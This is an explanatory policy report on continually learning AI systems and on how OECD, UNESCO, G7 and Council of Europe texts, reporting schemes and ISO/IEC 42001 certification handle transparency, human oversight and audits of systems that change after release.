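# Transparency and human oversight of AI systems that keep learning: what is required and how compliance is shown and audited

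## What is a continually learning AI system?

A continually learning AI system adapts its behaviour to experience after its release, through stored memory or changed parameters. Examples include a chatbot that remembers its user's job from one week to the next and a coding assistant that retrains on programmers' corrections. International principles and laws require AI to be transparent and open to human oversight. Companies mostly show that they comply by testing and documenting a system as it stands on one date, but a system that keeps learning may behave differently a month later.

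### Train, freeze, test, release

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters (also called weights in a neural network). People use the model as part of a wider system. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which a system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them. The distinction matters because a system can change while its model stays the same.

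Developers have mostly built AI systems in a fixed order, which Fazl Barez describes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The developer first trains the model, adjusting its parameters on large amounts of data, and then freezes the parameters. Evaluators test the frozen model with benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scored answers) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), and the developer releases that same model to the public. While people use it, the developer may gather feedback for months, train a second version, test it and swap it in. But only the unreleased version is being trained, so the model people are using does not learn.

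Because the system is frozen, laboratory test results also apply to the version the public uses. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the relevant properties temporal invariance and user invariance, meaning that the same input produces the same probability distribution of outputs whatever the date and whoever asks. The exact answer can still vary because language models choose their words partly at random, so two different replies to the same question are not evidence that the system has learned.

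### The levels of continual learning

To describe systems without this constancy, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduce an internal state, *z*. It includes everything in the system that can affect its next answer, including earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. The answer to an input *x* is drawn at random from a distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), which depends on both the state and the input. After each exchange, an update rule computes a new *z* from the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system, *z* keeps the value it had at release, so the distribution depends only on *x*. Beyond the frozen case, the framework has three levels of continual learning, which differ in which part of the state changes and how long the change lasts.

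A translation tool that treats every pasted sentence as new is a common example of a frozen system. If it mistranslates an idiom now, it will make the same mistake next year.

A system can also learn within a session. A language model reads its input through a context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, and earlier turns of a conversation stay in that window. Someone who asks a chatbot for shorter answers gets them for the rest of the conversation but has to ask again in a new one. This is a borderline case for an auditor. Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as continual learning and cite evidence that accuracy and safeguards can both weaken over long sessions. But a system that learns only in this way carries nothing over between sessions, so a tester who starts a new session gets the system as released, and it counts as frozen for the purposes of most audits.

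With stored memory, the change outlasts the session. The system writes information to an external store and reads it back later, but its weights don't change. For example, a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday, and on Friday the chatbot leaves the almonds out of a recipe. A coding agent's project notes work the same way, as do instruction files that an agent writes for itself to use later.

At the last level, the parameters themselves change in response to use. Barez's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, CodeBot's weights differ from those that evaluators tested, even though no one decided to release a new version.

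Definitions of continual learning differ. The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changed weights and excludes memory, because the two differ in how hard they are to repair. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is a good reason to worry more about changed weights, but it concerns repair after something has gone wrong. It does not settle whether an earlier test still describes the system, and a few hundred new notes in memory can undermine that test too.

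Changing a neural network's weights to teach it something new tends to overwrite what it already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and memory files mostly avoid it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, measured it while writing successive batches of facts into language models. After five later updates, retention of the first batch was 19.3%, but it rose to 84.8% when they mixed a sample of the earlier material into each new round. Over a full cycle of updates, scores on a common test of everyday reasoning also fell by 13.7 points, although the updates were unrelated to that test. Barez adds that safety training is stored in the same weights, so a model that forgets facts could also forget to refuse dangerous requests. That inference is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues did not measure refusals.

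Real systems can combine levels, which makes them harder to inspect. Engram, a company that works on AI memory, gave models a fixed set of notes and then trained them to use the notes better by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts (*Learning in a world of notes*, 2026). Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across the company's tests, but an inspector who read only the notes would have found no change.

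A provider can also update one shared model for everyone or let each customer's copy learn from that customer. In the first case, an auditor has one changing model to follow. In the second, the copies diverge, and Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that there may end up being at least as many models as users.

### Three sources of change

Drift is change over time in a system's behaviour or performance, whatever its cause. One cause is continual learning, in which the system adapts through an update rule that runs without a person deciding on each update.

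A provider can also update the system by retraining the model, editing the standing instructions or replacing a component. Users then have a different system under the same name. With an update, someone has decided on the change, and it normally has a date and a reason, although outsiders may learn neither.

The world can also change while the system stays the same. If a coding model finished training in January, its training data won't include a software library released in March, so its advice on current projects gets worse even though its parameters haven't changed. A hospital may start to treat older patients than those in the training data. Deployers can also change how a system is used. An employer that lets an assistant send emails, when previously it could only draft them, changes the consequences of a mistake without changing the model.

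These causes affect one another. A system's outputs influence what its users do next, which becomes its next input. In a learning system, that input then changes the system's state, so the system partly shapes the experience it learns from.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases and one-off retraining started by a user from their account of continual learning, because neither involves continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. This exclusion makes sense for a theory of how learning systems evolve, but it leaves out too much for an audit. An audit report describes a particular system and goes out of date when that system is replaced, whether by an update rule or a product team. Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two happened because, as Barez notes, providers disclose little about how often they update their models. The distinction is also becoming less clear in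 practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor ships weights retrained on users' responses as often as every five hours. Each set of weights is formally a new version, tested before release, but together they look much like a system that learns from use.

Provider updates have one advantage for oversight, because each update is a natural point to retest the system. When a system adapts itself, someone has to build in a point for retesting.

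### What is in use at the end of 2026

Stored memory is ordinary by now. Hornstein (2026), in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, describes how ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, while Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. Engram called text memory, in the form of notes, wikis and skill files, the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting in an environment, for instance by running programs or editing files.)

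The evidence on systems that learn by changing their weights is more mixed. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into many different systems) that updated itself through everyday use. A month later Barez judged that continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for the most capable models. Both statements are about a year old, which is a long time in this field, but they still appear to hold. Engram's November 2026 description of how agents learn would be odd if leading general-purpose models were already updating their weights during use.

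The exceptions are narrower products, such as Cursor's models, which write code. In factories, cameras with image-recognition software inspect parts on the line, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that the software company MVTec has developed a continual-learning feature to help such systems adapt when production conditions change. Vendors are starting to sell the idea more widely. Noeri, a company with $110 million in new funding, uses its web page *The plural of intelligence* to offer businesses specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work", and lists upgrades to tools and models among their features. This is marketing copy, so it is weak evidence of what customers are running.

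Research has gone further than the products. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that collects records of an agent's live work, trains on them and loads the updated weights into the running service. The system runs behind an ordinary chat interface, so the software that calls the model need not change when the model does. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own parameters and repairs a deliberately damaged copy of itself. These results make it unwise to plan oversight on the assumption that weights will stay fixed between releases, although neither paper shows that its technique is ready for a hospital or a bank.

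### Who answers for the system, and for what

Responsibility usually falls on two organisations. The provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. The deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does when it screens job applications with a hiring tool.

Transparency means disclosing what a system is, how it works, what its limits are and when somebody is using it. Explainability is narrower and means being able to give an affected person or an overseer understandable reasons for an output. For example, transparency lets a rejected job applicant learn that software ranked her application, and explainability lets her find out why it ranked her low. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override, correct or stop a system. In the applicant's case, it might be a recruiter with the time and authority to reverse the ranking.

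Much of the proof of compliance comes from conformity assessments and audits. A conformity assessment shows, before a product is released, that it meets the legal requirements. In an audit, someone other than the people who built or run a system or organisation examines it against a stated standard. Companies also conduct internal audits, which lack that independence.

Continual learning complicates the division of labour between provider and deployer. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, a software firm that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is least able to notice or prevent it, while the developer has the expertise to do so but has lost some control over the model. His example assumes a kind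 of learning that general-purpose models do not yet have, but stored memory already gives deployers and users some influence over how a system behaves after the provider has finished testing it.

### Proof of a state, duty over a period

Suppose a provider completes its conformity assessment in March and a hospital uses the system until December. The assessment describes the system as it was in March, but the duties to be open about the system's limits and to keep people able to correct or stop it apply for the whole period of use. If the system is frozen, the March evidence about the system itself can be used throughout, and the hospital need only watch for changes in its patients and procedures. If the system keeps learning, somebody must either show that the March results still describe it in December or produce new results.

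Liu and colleagues argue that this loss of certification limits continual learning in deployment more than computing time does. Between its release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, red-team reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. Many models are released with each weight rounded to one of a few permitted values to save space, so each stored value represents a small interval. Liu and colleagues propose adding new knowledge only through changes that keep each weight within its interval. Rounding the updated weights again then reproduces the released file bit for bit, and the operator can withdraw an update by subtracting it.

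This lets an auditor who needs a fixed baseline recover the certified file, but it does not certify the updated model that is answering questions. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the updated model is a different function from the released one, and they do not claim that the release's validation applies to it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system's behaviour changes over time. They consider testing after every adaptation step ideal but infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user.

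## What do international AI principles require on transparency and human oversight?

The broadest rules on AI transparency and human oversight are in four international texts: recommendations by the OECD and UNESCO, a code of conduct from the G7, and a treaty from the Council of Europe. All four call for transparency, but they differ much more on human oversight. None of them sets how often anyone must check a system once people are using it.

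### Who has to follow them

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came first. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, and its Council revised the text in 2023 and 2024. Non-member governments can also sign up. According to *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles by the 2024 revision. The principles apply to governments and to "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active role in a system's life cycle, such as the provider of a hiring tool or the employer who uses it. OECD recommendations are political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to meet, but they are not legally binding.

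UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has wider support. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted it in November 2021, according to a UNESCO brochure. It covers everyone involved in a system's life cycle, but states apply it voluntarily. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some member states were known to use AI for mass surveillance, which the text rejects. Adopting the principles is therefore poor evidence that a government follows them.

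The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is narrower because it mainly addresses organisations that develop the most advanced systems, rather than those that use them, such as a hospital that buys access to a leading chatbot. The G7, a group of seven large economies, adopted it in October 2023 as voluntary guidance.

The only treaty among the four is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The treaty binds states, which must apply it to their public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private activity, a state can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures" against the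 risks. Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The treaty is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, in May. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more parties had ratified right after the page's late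 October count, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

### Adaptive systems fall within the definition

In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly because some systems continue to evolve after release. The new definition describes a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or generated content, that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. Under this definition, systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

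The treaty's drafters copied this definition almost word for word so that countries would use the same terms and different rules could work together, according to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council published the report alongside the treaty to help readers understand it, not as an authoritative interpretation.

Under both texts, chatbots with stored memory and models that retrain themselves are AI systems. The principles still apply to a product that has changed since release. However, the sentence on adaptiveness is only descriptive, and neither text adds a duty for systems that adapt more than others.

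### What people should be told

Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with an AI tool that keeps learning. Under the OECD's principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, the provider and the employer should help people understand in general what the tool can and cannot do, and should tell applicants that they are dealing with AI. Where feasible and useful, they should also explain in plain language which data, factors and logic led to a ranking. They should give applicants who lose out enough information to challenge the result.

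A result is harder to explain or challenge when the tool keeps learning. An applicant who was turned down in March and complains in December needs an explanation of the tool as it worked in March, but a provider that has kept only the current weights cannot rerun the decision. Under Principle 1.5, on accountability, AI actors should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's life cycle, so that they can analyse its outputs and answer questions about them. On a natural reading, this includes the interactions the system learned from and the updates that followed, but the principle mentions neither and sets no period for keeping the records.

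Under UNESCO's recommendation, people should know when a decision about them relies on AI, and they should be able to ask for the reasons and put their case to a member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The appropriate level of transparency depends on the context, since openness can conflict with privacy, safety and security.

The Council of Europe treaty leaves more to governments. Article 8 requires each state to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. Article 15 requires states to seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human.

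Article 14, on remedies, sets firmer requirements for systems that could significantly affect human rights. States must ensure that relevant information about these systems and their use is recorded and given to authorised bodies. Where appropriate, affected people must also receive it, in enough detail to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. They must also be able to complain to an authority. Each state decides which effects are significant.

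The G7 code puts more weight on public reporting. It calls on developers to publish a transparency report for every significant new release and keep it up to date. The report should include details of safety evaluations and red-teaming, the system's capacities and limits, and its risks to society. Of everything the four texts call for, this report is the closest to a document that an outsider could check.

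None of these requirements guarantees a full explanation. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report to the treaty acknowledges that even the people who design or deploy a system often cannot readily retrace how it reached a particular output. It describes transparency in such cases as "a question of degree". The report also expects states to balance disclosure against other interests, including trade secrets.

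### What control people should keep

The OECD's AI principles are the plainest on human oversight. Principle 1.2(b) calls for safeguards such as a "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse and uses the provider did not intend. Under Principle 1.4(b), which the OECD strengthened in 2024, people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

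An operator can override or switch off a learning system much like a frozen one, but repairing it is harder. If a stored note causes the bad behaviour, deleting the note may be enough. If the cause is in the weights, nobody yet knows how to remove it reliably, as Barez warned. The practical substitute is to restore an earlier version, but this works only if the provider kept one, and it loses anything useful the system has learned since.

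In UNESCO's recommendation, the principle of human oversight and determination is mainly about responsibility. People may hand over control to an AI system in limited contexts, but the decision to do so and the ultimate responsibility remain theirs. As a rule, they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. When a system keeps learning, a decision to hand over control can become outdated. For example, a hospital that agreed in March to let a system sort referrals agreed to the system as it was then, and the principle does not specify when the hospital has to decide again.

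The Council of Europe treaty does not expressly require human oversight, although Article 8 uses the word "oversight". Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, explains that the article refers to supervision by institutions, for example through audits or regulators. Human oversight in the narrower sense means that a person reviews, approves or overrules individual outputs.

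The first draft, from June 2022, included a right to human review of decisions that AI made or substantially informed. It also required, where appropriate, an option to deal with a human. The drafters had removed the right to review by July 2023 and the option to deal with a human by December. A bracketed mention of the importance of human review remained until they deleted it in the final round of negotiations. They met in private, so the official record gives no reason, but Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on the subject.

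The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that where AI makes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, safeguards should include human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override, and its overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. Such limits matter more for a system that keeps learning, because later training could gradually remove a limit that exists only in the model's weights, but not one in the surrounding software.

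Amoroso concludes that this passage helps with interpretation but does not create an obligation, because the drafters wrote "should" and said that the report was not authoritative. But Amoroso argues that a duty can still follow from human rights law more generally, which requires states to take positive steps to protect people. AI systems make strange errors, and a person can catch errors that the system cannot. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis on Cambridge University Press's website, makes the related argument that the treaty's principles can help shape human rights standards as they develop.

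Amoroso's argument seems plausible for serious decisions about individuals. But it would be hard to read the requirement back into the treaty itself, because negotiators removed it piece by piece. The argument also depends on reviewers catching the errors, which is an empirical question.

The G7 code lists eleven actions, including monitoring systems after release and sharing information about incidents, but none is about a person's ability to override or stop a system.

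### Change after release

The OECD divides an AI system's life cycle into phases, from planning and data collection through building, testing and release to operation and retirement. The phases can repeat and need not happen in order, which suits a system that keeps learning while people use it. Systems should be safe throughout, and AI actors should manage risks in every phase "on an ongoing basis".

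Article 16 of the Council of Europe treaty requires states to have measures for managing risk that apply repeatedly over the life cycle and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, these measures must also require testing before a system's first use and again when it is "significantly modified". Neither the OECD nor the G7 text links new testing to changes in the system. The treaty's Explanatory Report describes the initial risk assessment as only the first step in a much longer process and calls for technical documentation to be regularly updated. It adds that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

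The G7 code recommends that developers test AI systems at several checkpoints over the life cycle, especially before release, and watch for new risks afterwards. Its list of risks includes models that copy themselves or train other models, but not models that retrain themselves. The code also recommends labelling AI-generated content with an identifier for the model or service that produced it. If the weights change every few hours, or differ between customers, a product name will not identify which version produced the content.

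| Text | Addressed to | Binding? | Disclosure | Human control | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Governments and all AI actors | No | General information for the public; reasons and grounds for challenge for affected people | Override, repair, safe decommissioning | Ongoing risk management in every phase |
| UNESCO | States and all AI actors | No | Notice that a decision relies on AI; reasons on request | Ultimate responsibility stays with people; staff can correct decisions | Principles apply over the whole life cycle |
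| Council of Europe | States | Yes, once in force, for states that ratify | Notice of AI; records for authorised bodies; enough information to contest a decision | No express duty in the treaty | Monitoring; new tests after significant modification |
| G7 | Developers of the most advanced systems | No | Public report for each significant new release | No specific action | Monitoring; tests at several checkpoints; up-to-date reports |

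### Does "the whole life cycle" already cover learning?

Systems that keep learning arguably need no new principles, because the existing ones apply from design to retirement. The Council of Europe's AI treaty reflects similar reasoning. According to its Explanatory Report, the treaty refers to the life cycle partly to be future-proof, and adaptability is among the features of AI that make transparency and oversight necessary.

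This is right about scope. CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that learns from programmers' corrections, is still an AI system in operation six months after release, so the principles still apply to it. The treaty exempts most research and development, but only for systems not yet available for use. Training the system while customers are using it does not seem to qualify.

The claim is much less convincing as a description of what anyone has to do, because the most concrete duties are triggered by specific events. The G7's transparency report is due on a *significant* new release, and the treaty's repeat test is due when a system has been *significantly* modified. These events are easy to spot in a frozen system, which changes only when someone changes it, but CodeBot changes all the time. No single update is likely to be significant, but six months of updates may be, and it is unclear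 from either text whether they should be counted together.

Cursor ships retrained weights as often as every five hours. If every set of weights counted as a significant new release, the company would owe four or five transparency reports a day. If none did, it might never owe another report, however far the model had moved from the version in the last one. A chatbot that learns only through stored memory can also start to behave differently for each user without any new release.

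Other duties apply without a triggering event. Monitoring, ongoing risk management and keeping reports up to date all fit a learning system fairly well, but these duties have no numerical requirements. One provider might check its system every hour and another once a year, and both could describe their checks as ongoing.

### What could an auditor measure?

An auditor has to know what would count as failing, but these requirements are worded in general terms. The OECD's principles on human oversight, transparency and traceability all use the phrase "appropriate to the context" and refer to the state of the art. The treaty uses similar terms, such as "adequate" and "where appropriate". Amoroso describes the treaty's language on procedural safeguards as "in search of meaning".

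Two hospitals might use the same learning system to sort referrals. One gives its doctors new accuracy figures every month, while the other provided them only once, when it bought the system. An auditor may well think the second hospital careless, but would struggle to fail it on the wording of any of these texts.

The reference to the state of the art can even weaken the requirement. If nobody can explain how a retrained model reached a particular output, a provider that explains very little is still consistent with the state of the art. A provider could therefore have to explain less because it chose a design that is harder to explain. A regulator might reply that context can also strengthen the requirement, since the treaty's drafters consider explanations essential in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. The wording allows both readings, though the regulator's may be the better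 one.

An auditor can check some of what the principles require, including whether job applicants know they are dealing with AI, whether an operator can switch the system off, whether there is a way to complain, and whether and when a developer published a report. These checks are useful, but most would give the same result for a frozen system as for one that keeps learning. When a system keeps learning, its earlier test results may no longer hold and its published limits may no longer be accurate. On those points, the auditor has only words like "ongoing" and "up to date" to apply.

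Defenders of the principles reply that they were never meant to be enough on their own. *Evolving with innovation* presents their non-binding status as a strength because each government can adapt them to its own circumstances, and it emphasises how countries build them into national strategies and regulations. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says the treaty's principles are deliberately general so that states can apply them flexibly as circumstances change, and it sees an important role for technical standards in filling the gaps. The G7 described its code as something for organisations to follow while governments develop more lasting or detailed rules.

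This argument has some merit. If the OECD had written an annual retest into its 2019 principles, that interval would look odd today for a model that changes every five hours. The principles also influence law. The treaty now includes the OECD's definition, and the EU plans to implement the treaty's principles for private companies through the AI Act, which has far more detailed requirements.

But that reply works only if someone fills in the detail, and the treaty doesn't require anyone to. The drafters accept that a state may rely on existing laws, administrative measures or even non-binding guidance. A state could therefore ratify the treaty without deciding when a series of small updates becomes a significant modification. A shared definition of AI doesn't settle that either, since countries can agree that some systems adapt after release and still disagree about how much adaptation calls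 for a new test.

The reply is a good defence of how the principles are written, but the auditor is still right that a provider cannot prove its learning system follows the OECD principles the way it could prove it had met a numerical limit. The provider can only show that it has met a law, standard or reporting scheme that makes the principles specific, and the value of that proof depends on how well the scheme deals with changes in the system.

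## How do governments and companies show that they follow the principles?

Governments and companies mostly show that they follow AI principles by describing their own policies and procedures. Companies can publish answers to an OECD questionnaire or hire an outside auditor to certify how they manage AI, while governments take part in reviews of their laws and institutions. Little of this involves testing an AI system. Because a procedure can stay the same while a system keeps learning, this evidence stays current longer than test results would, but it reveals less about what the system does.

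### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary public reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code of conduct. Organisations that develop or use advanced AI answer a questionnaire about how they manage its risks. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which had 39 questions covering seven areas: identifying risks, managing risk and security, reporting on AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society.

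Each organisation writes its own answers and attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes them in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, and being listed as a participant does not mean that an organisation has been endorsed or certified as complying with the code.

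The OECD can remove an organisation from that list if its report is inaccurate or its actions don't match what it reported. But OECD staff don't check the answers, so a journalist, a customer or a former employee would probably have to notice the problem first.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting form, which is simpler and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers. By late November 2026, the OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, but so did a preparatory school in South Korea, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many leading developers take part.

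The rules in the pilot for version 2.0 require a new report at least every 12 months, although the launch announcement only invited organisations to update theirs annually. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had no 2026 report on the list by late November. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but some, such as Mistral AI, had not yet filed either. They may just be late. The OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

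Yearly reporting is slow for a system that keeps learning. A provider that released new weights every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, could make about 1,750 updates between reports.

### How much the reports reveal

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 submissions. On its release, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. That may be true, but the evidence was the organisations' own accounts of themselves.

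Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and differed in what they covered. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Readers looking for information about a particular chatbot would therefore often have found only a description of the company's general practices.

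The answers were also hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some linked to their own web pages instead of answering. They can edit those pages later, so future readers may find different evidence there.

The survey used a convenience sample, recruited partly through LinkedIn, so it can't show how widely people know or value the scheme. But the criticisms of the reports don't depend on the survey, because anyone can check them against the published documents.

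Some of the vagueness came from the questionnaire. Many questions asked whether an organisation does something but not how, which made it easy to answer in general terms. Companies also wrote for different readers. An OECD article also titled *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Some wrote for regulators and others for business customers or the public, and many found agreeing on the answers internally as valuable as publishing them. When researchers proposed scoring the reports, several participants at a meeting in Tokyo strongly objected, partly because they feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part.

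Version 2.0 makes the answers easier to compare. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examines 31 reports from June to September 2026, 26 of them from organisations that build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the memory it can access. The others may do so without having mentioned it. If they assess only the model, they could miss a change in behaviour that comes entirely from what an agent has learned and stored in memory.

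Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. They also suggest updating the report after major changes, such as a new use, a jump in capability or a serious incident, instead of on a fixed schedule. This would suit a provider that releases a new model every few months, but a system that changes a little every day might never trigger an update.

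The reports may be worth more when companies base them on evidence they must also prepare for a regulator. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company could reuse its EU evidence for these, though the OECD still wouldn't check whether the company had summarised it fairly.

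### Reviews of governments and impact assessments

The OECD's review of its AI principles mostly consists of governments reviewing governments. The OECD Council told its Digital Policy Committee, on which member governments sit, to report after five years and "regularly thereafter" on how countries were implementing the Recommendation, but didn't set an interval for the later reports. The committee's 2024 report concluded that countries were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained relevant, but that some provisions needed updating.

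Between these reports, the OECD tracks what individual countries do. It keeps a database of AI policies that governments can update directly, with entries from more than seventy governments according to *Evolving with innovation*. It also publishes an index of how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. This is reasonable evidence that a government has acted, but a country can have a national AI strategy, a new regulator and an entry in the database even if its hospitals never retest the software they use.

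In 2023, UNESCO published separate tools for assessing countries and AI systems. In the Readiness Assessment Methodology, the tool for countries, a national team and UNESCO work through questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. The result is a country report with recommendations. The assessment does not include inspecting AI systems, though it might show that no public body has the staff to do so.

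UNESCO designed its Ethical Impact Assessment mainly for officials who buy AI for the public sector, and they use it to assess a particular system. They ask what the system is for, whether it needs to use AI at all, who it could harm and how well it meets each principle in UNESCO's recommendation. The buyer has power at this stage because it can refuse to sign the contract. But if the system then learns from use, a year later it may differ from the one the buyer assessed.

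The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, whose name refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, deals with this more directly. The organisation's AI committee adopted it in November 2024 as optional guidance, so states can use it or another method to help meet the treaty's duties on risk management.

HUDERIA has four parts. The people responsible for a system first study its purpose, design and setting to find out where it could cause harm. Next, they consult the people the system may affect. They then judge how serious each possible harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and how people can seek a remedy.

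HUDERIA also calls for repeated reviews, because both the system and its surroundings can change. For example, a hospital whose referral software has retrained on data from new patients would go back to its assessment and ask whether the software had become more likely to overlook urgent cases among older people. The hospital would need new test results to answer that, and it largely decides for itself when to carry out a review.

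### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Unlike these self-assessments and public reports, certification involves an outsider who checks the evidence. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation directs its work on AI. Both providers and deployers can seek certification. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes certificates as voluntary and typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

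Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that retrains every week on recruiters' decisions. To get a certificate, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company decides which products and departments the management system covers. It writes an AI policy and gives named people responsibility for carrying it out.
2. It assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, then chooses controls. One might be a rule that staff test each week's version for bias against women before releasing it.
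3. It follows these procedures for a while, keeps records, audits itself and corrects what it finds.
4. A certification body reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow the procedures. Here, the auditors might ask for the bias tests from six different weeks.
5. If the evidence meets the standard, the certification body issues the certificate. It returns for the yearly surveillance audits and must renew the certificate at the end of the term.

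In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies, which decide whether a certifier is competent, can use it to check certifiers.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bars certifiers from advising clients on managing AI or carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name. It also requires an audit team to know AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business, although no one person needs to know it all. ISO's list of contents for the published standard includes clauses on special audits and on suspending or withdrawing certificates, so a certifier has ways to respond if something goes wrong between regular visits.

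For the hiring company, the certificate is evidence that there is a procedure for testing each version and that staff followed it in the weeks the auditors sampled. A company that has never tested an update, or can't say who approved one, should have trouble passing the audit.

The auditors examined the company's records and did not test the tool themselves, so the certificate is not evidence that this week's version treats women fairly. It also doesn't show that the company's bias test is a good one. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define how much risk is unacceptable, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that this limit has to come from the context, a contract or the law. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI in physical systems such as driverless cars, also distinguishes conformity with the standard from an evaluation of the AI itself; a certificate does not establish that a deployed system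 is safe or secure.

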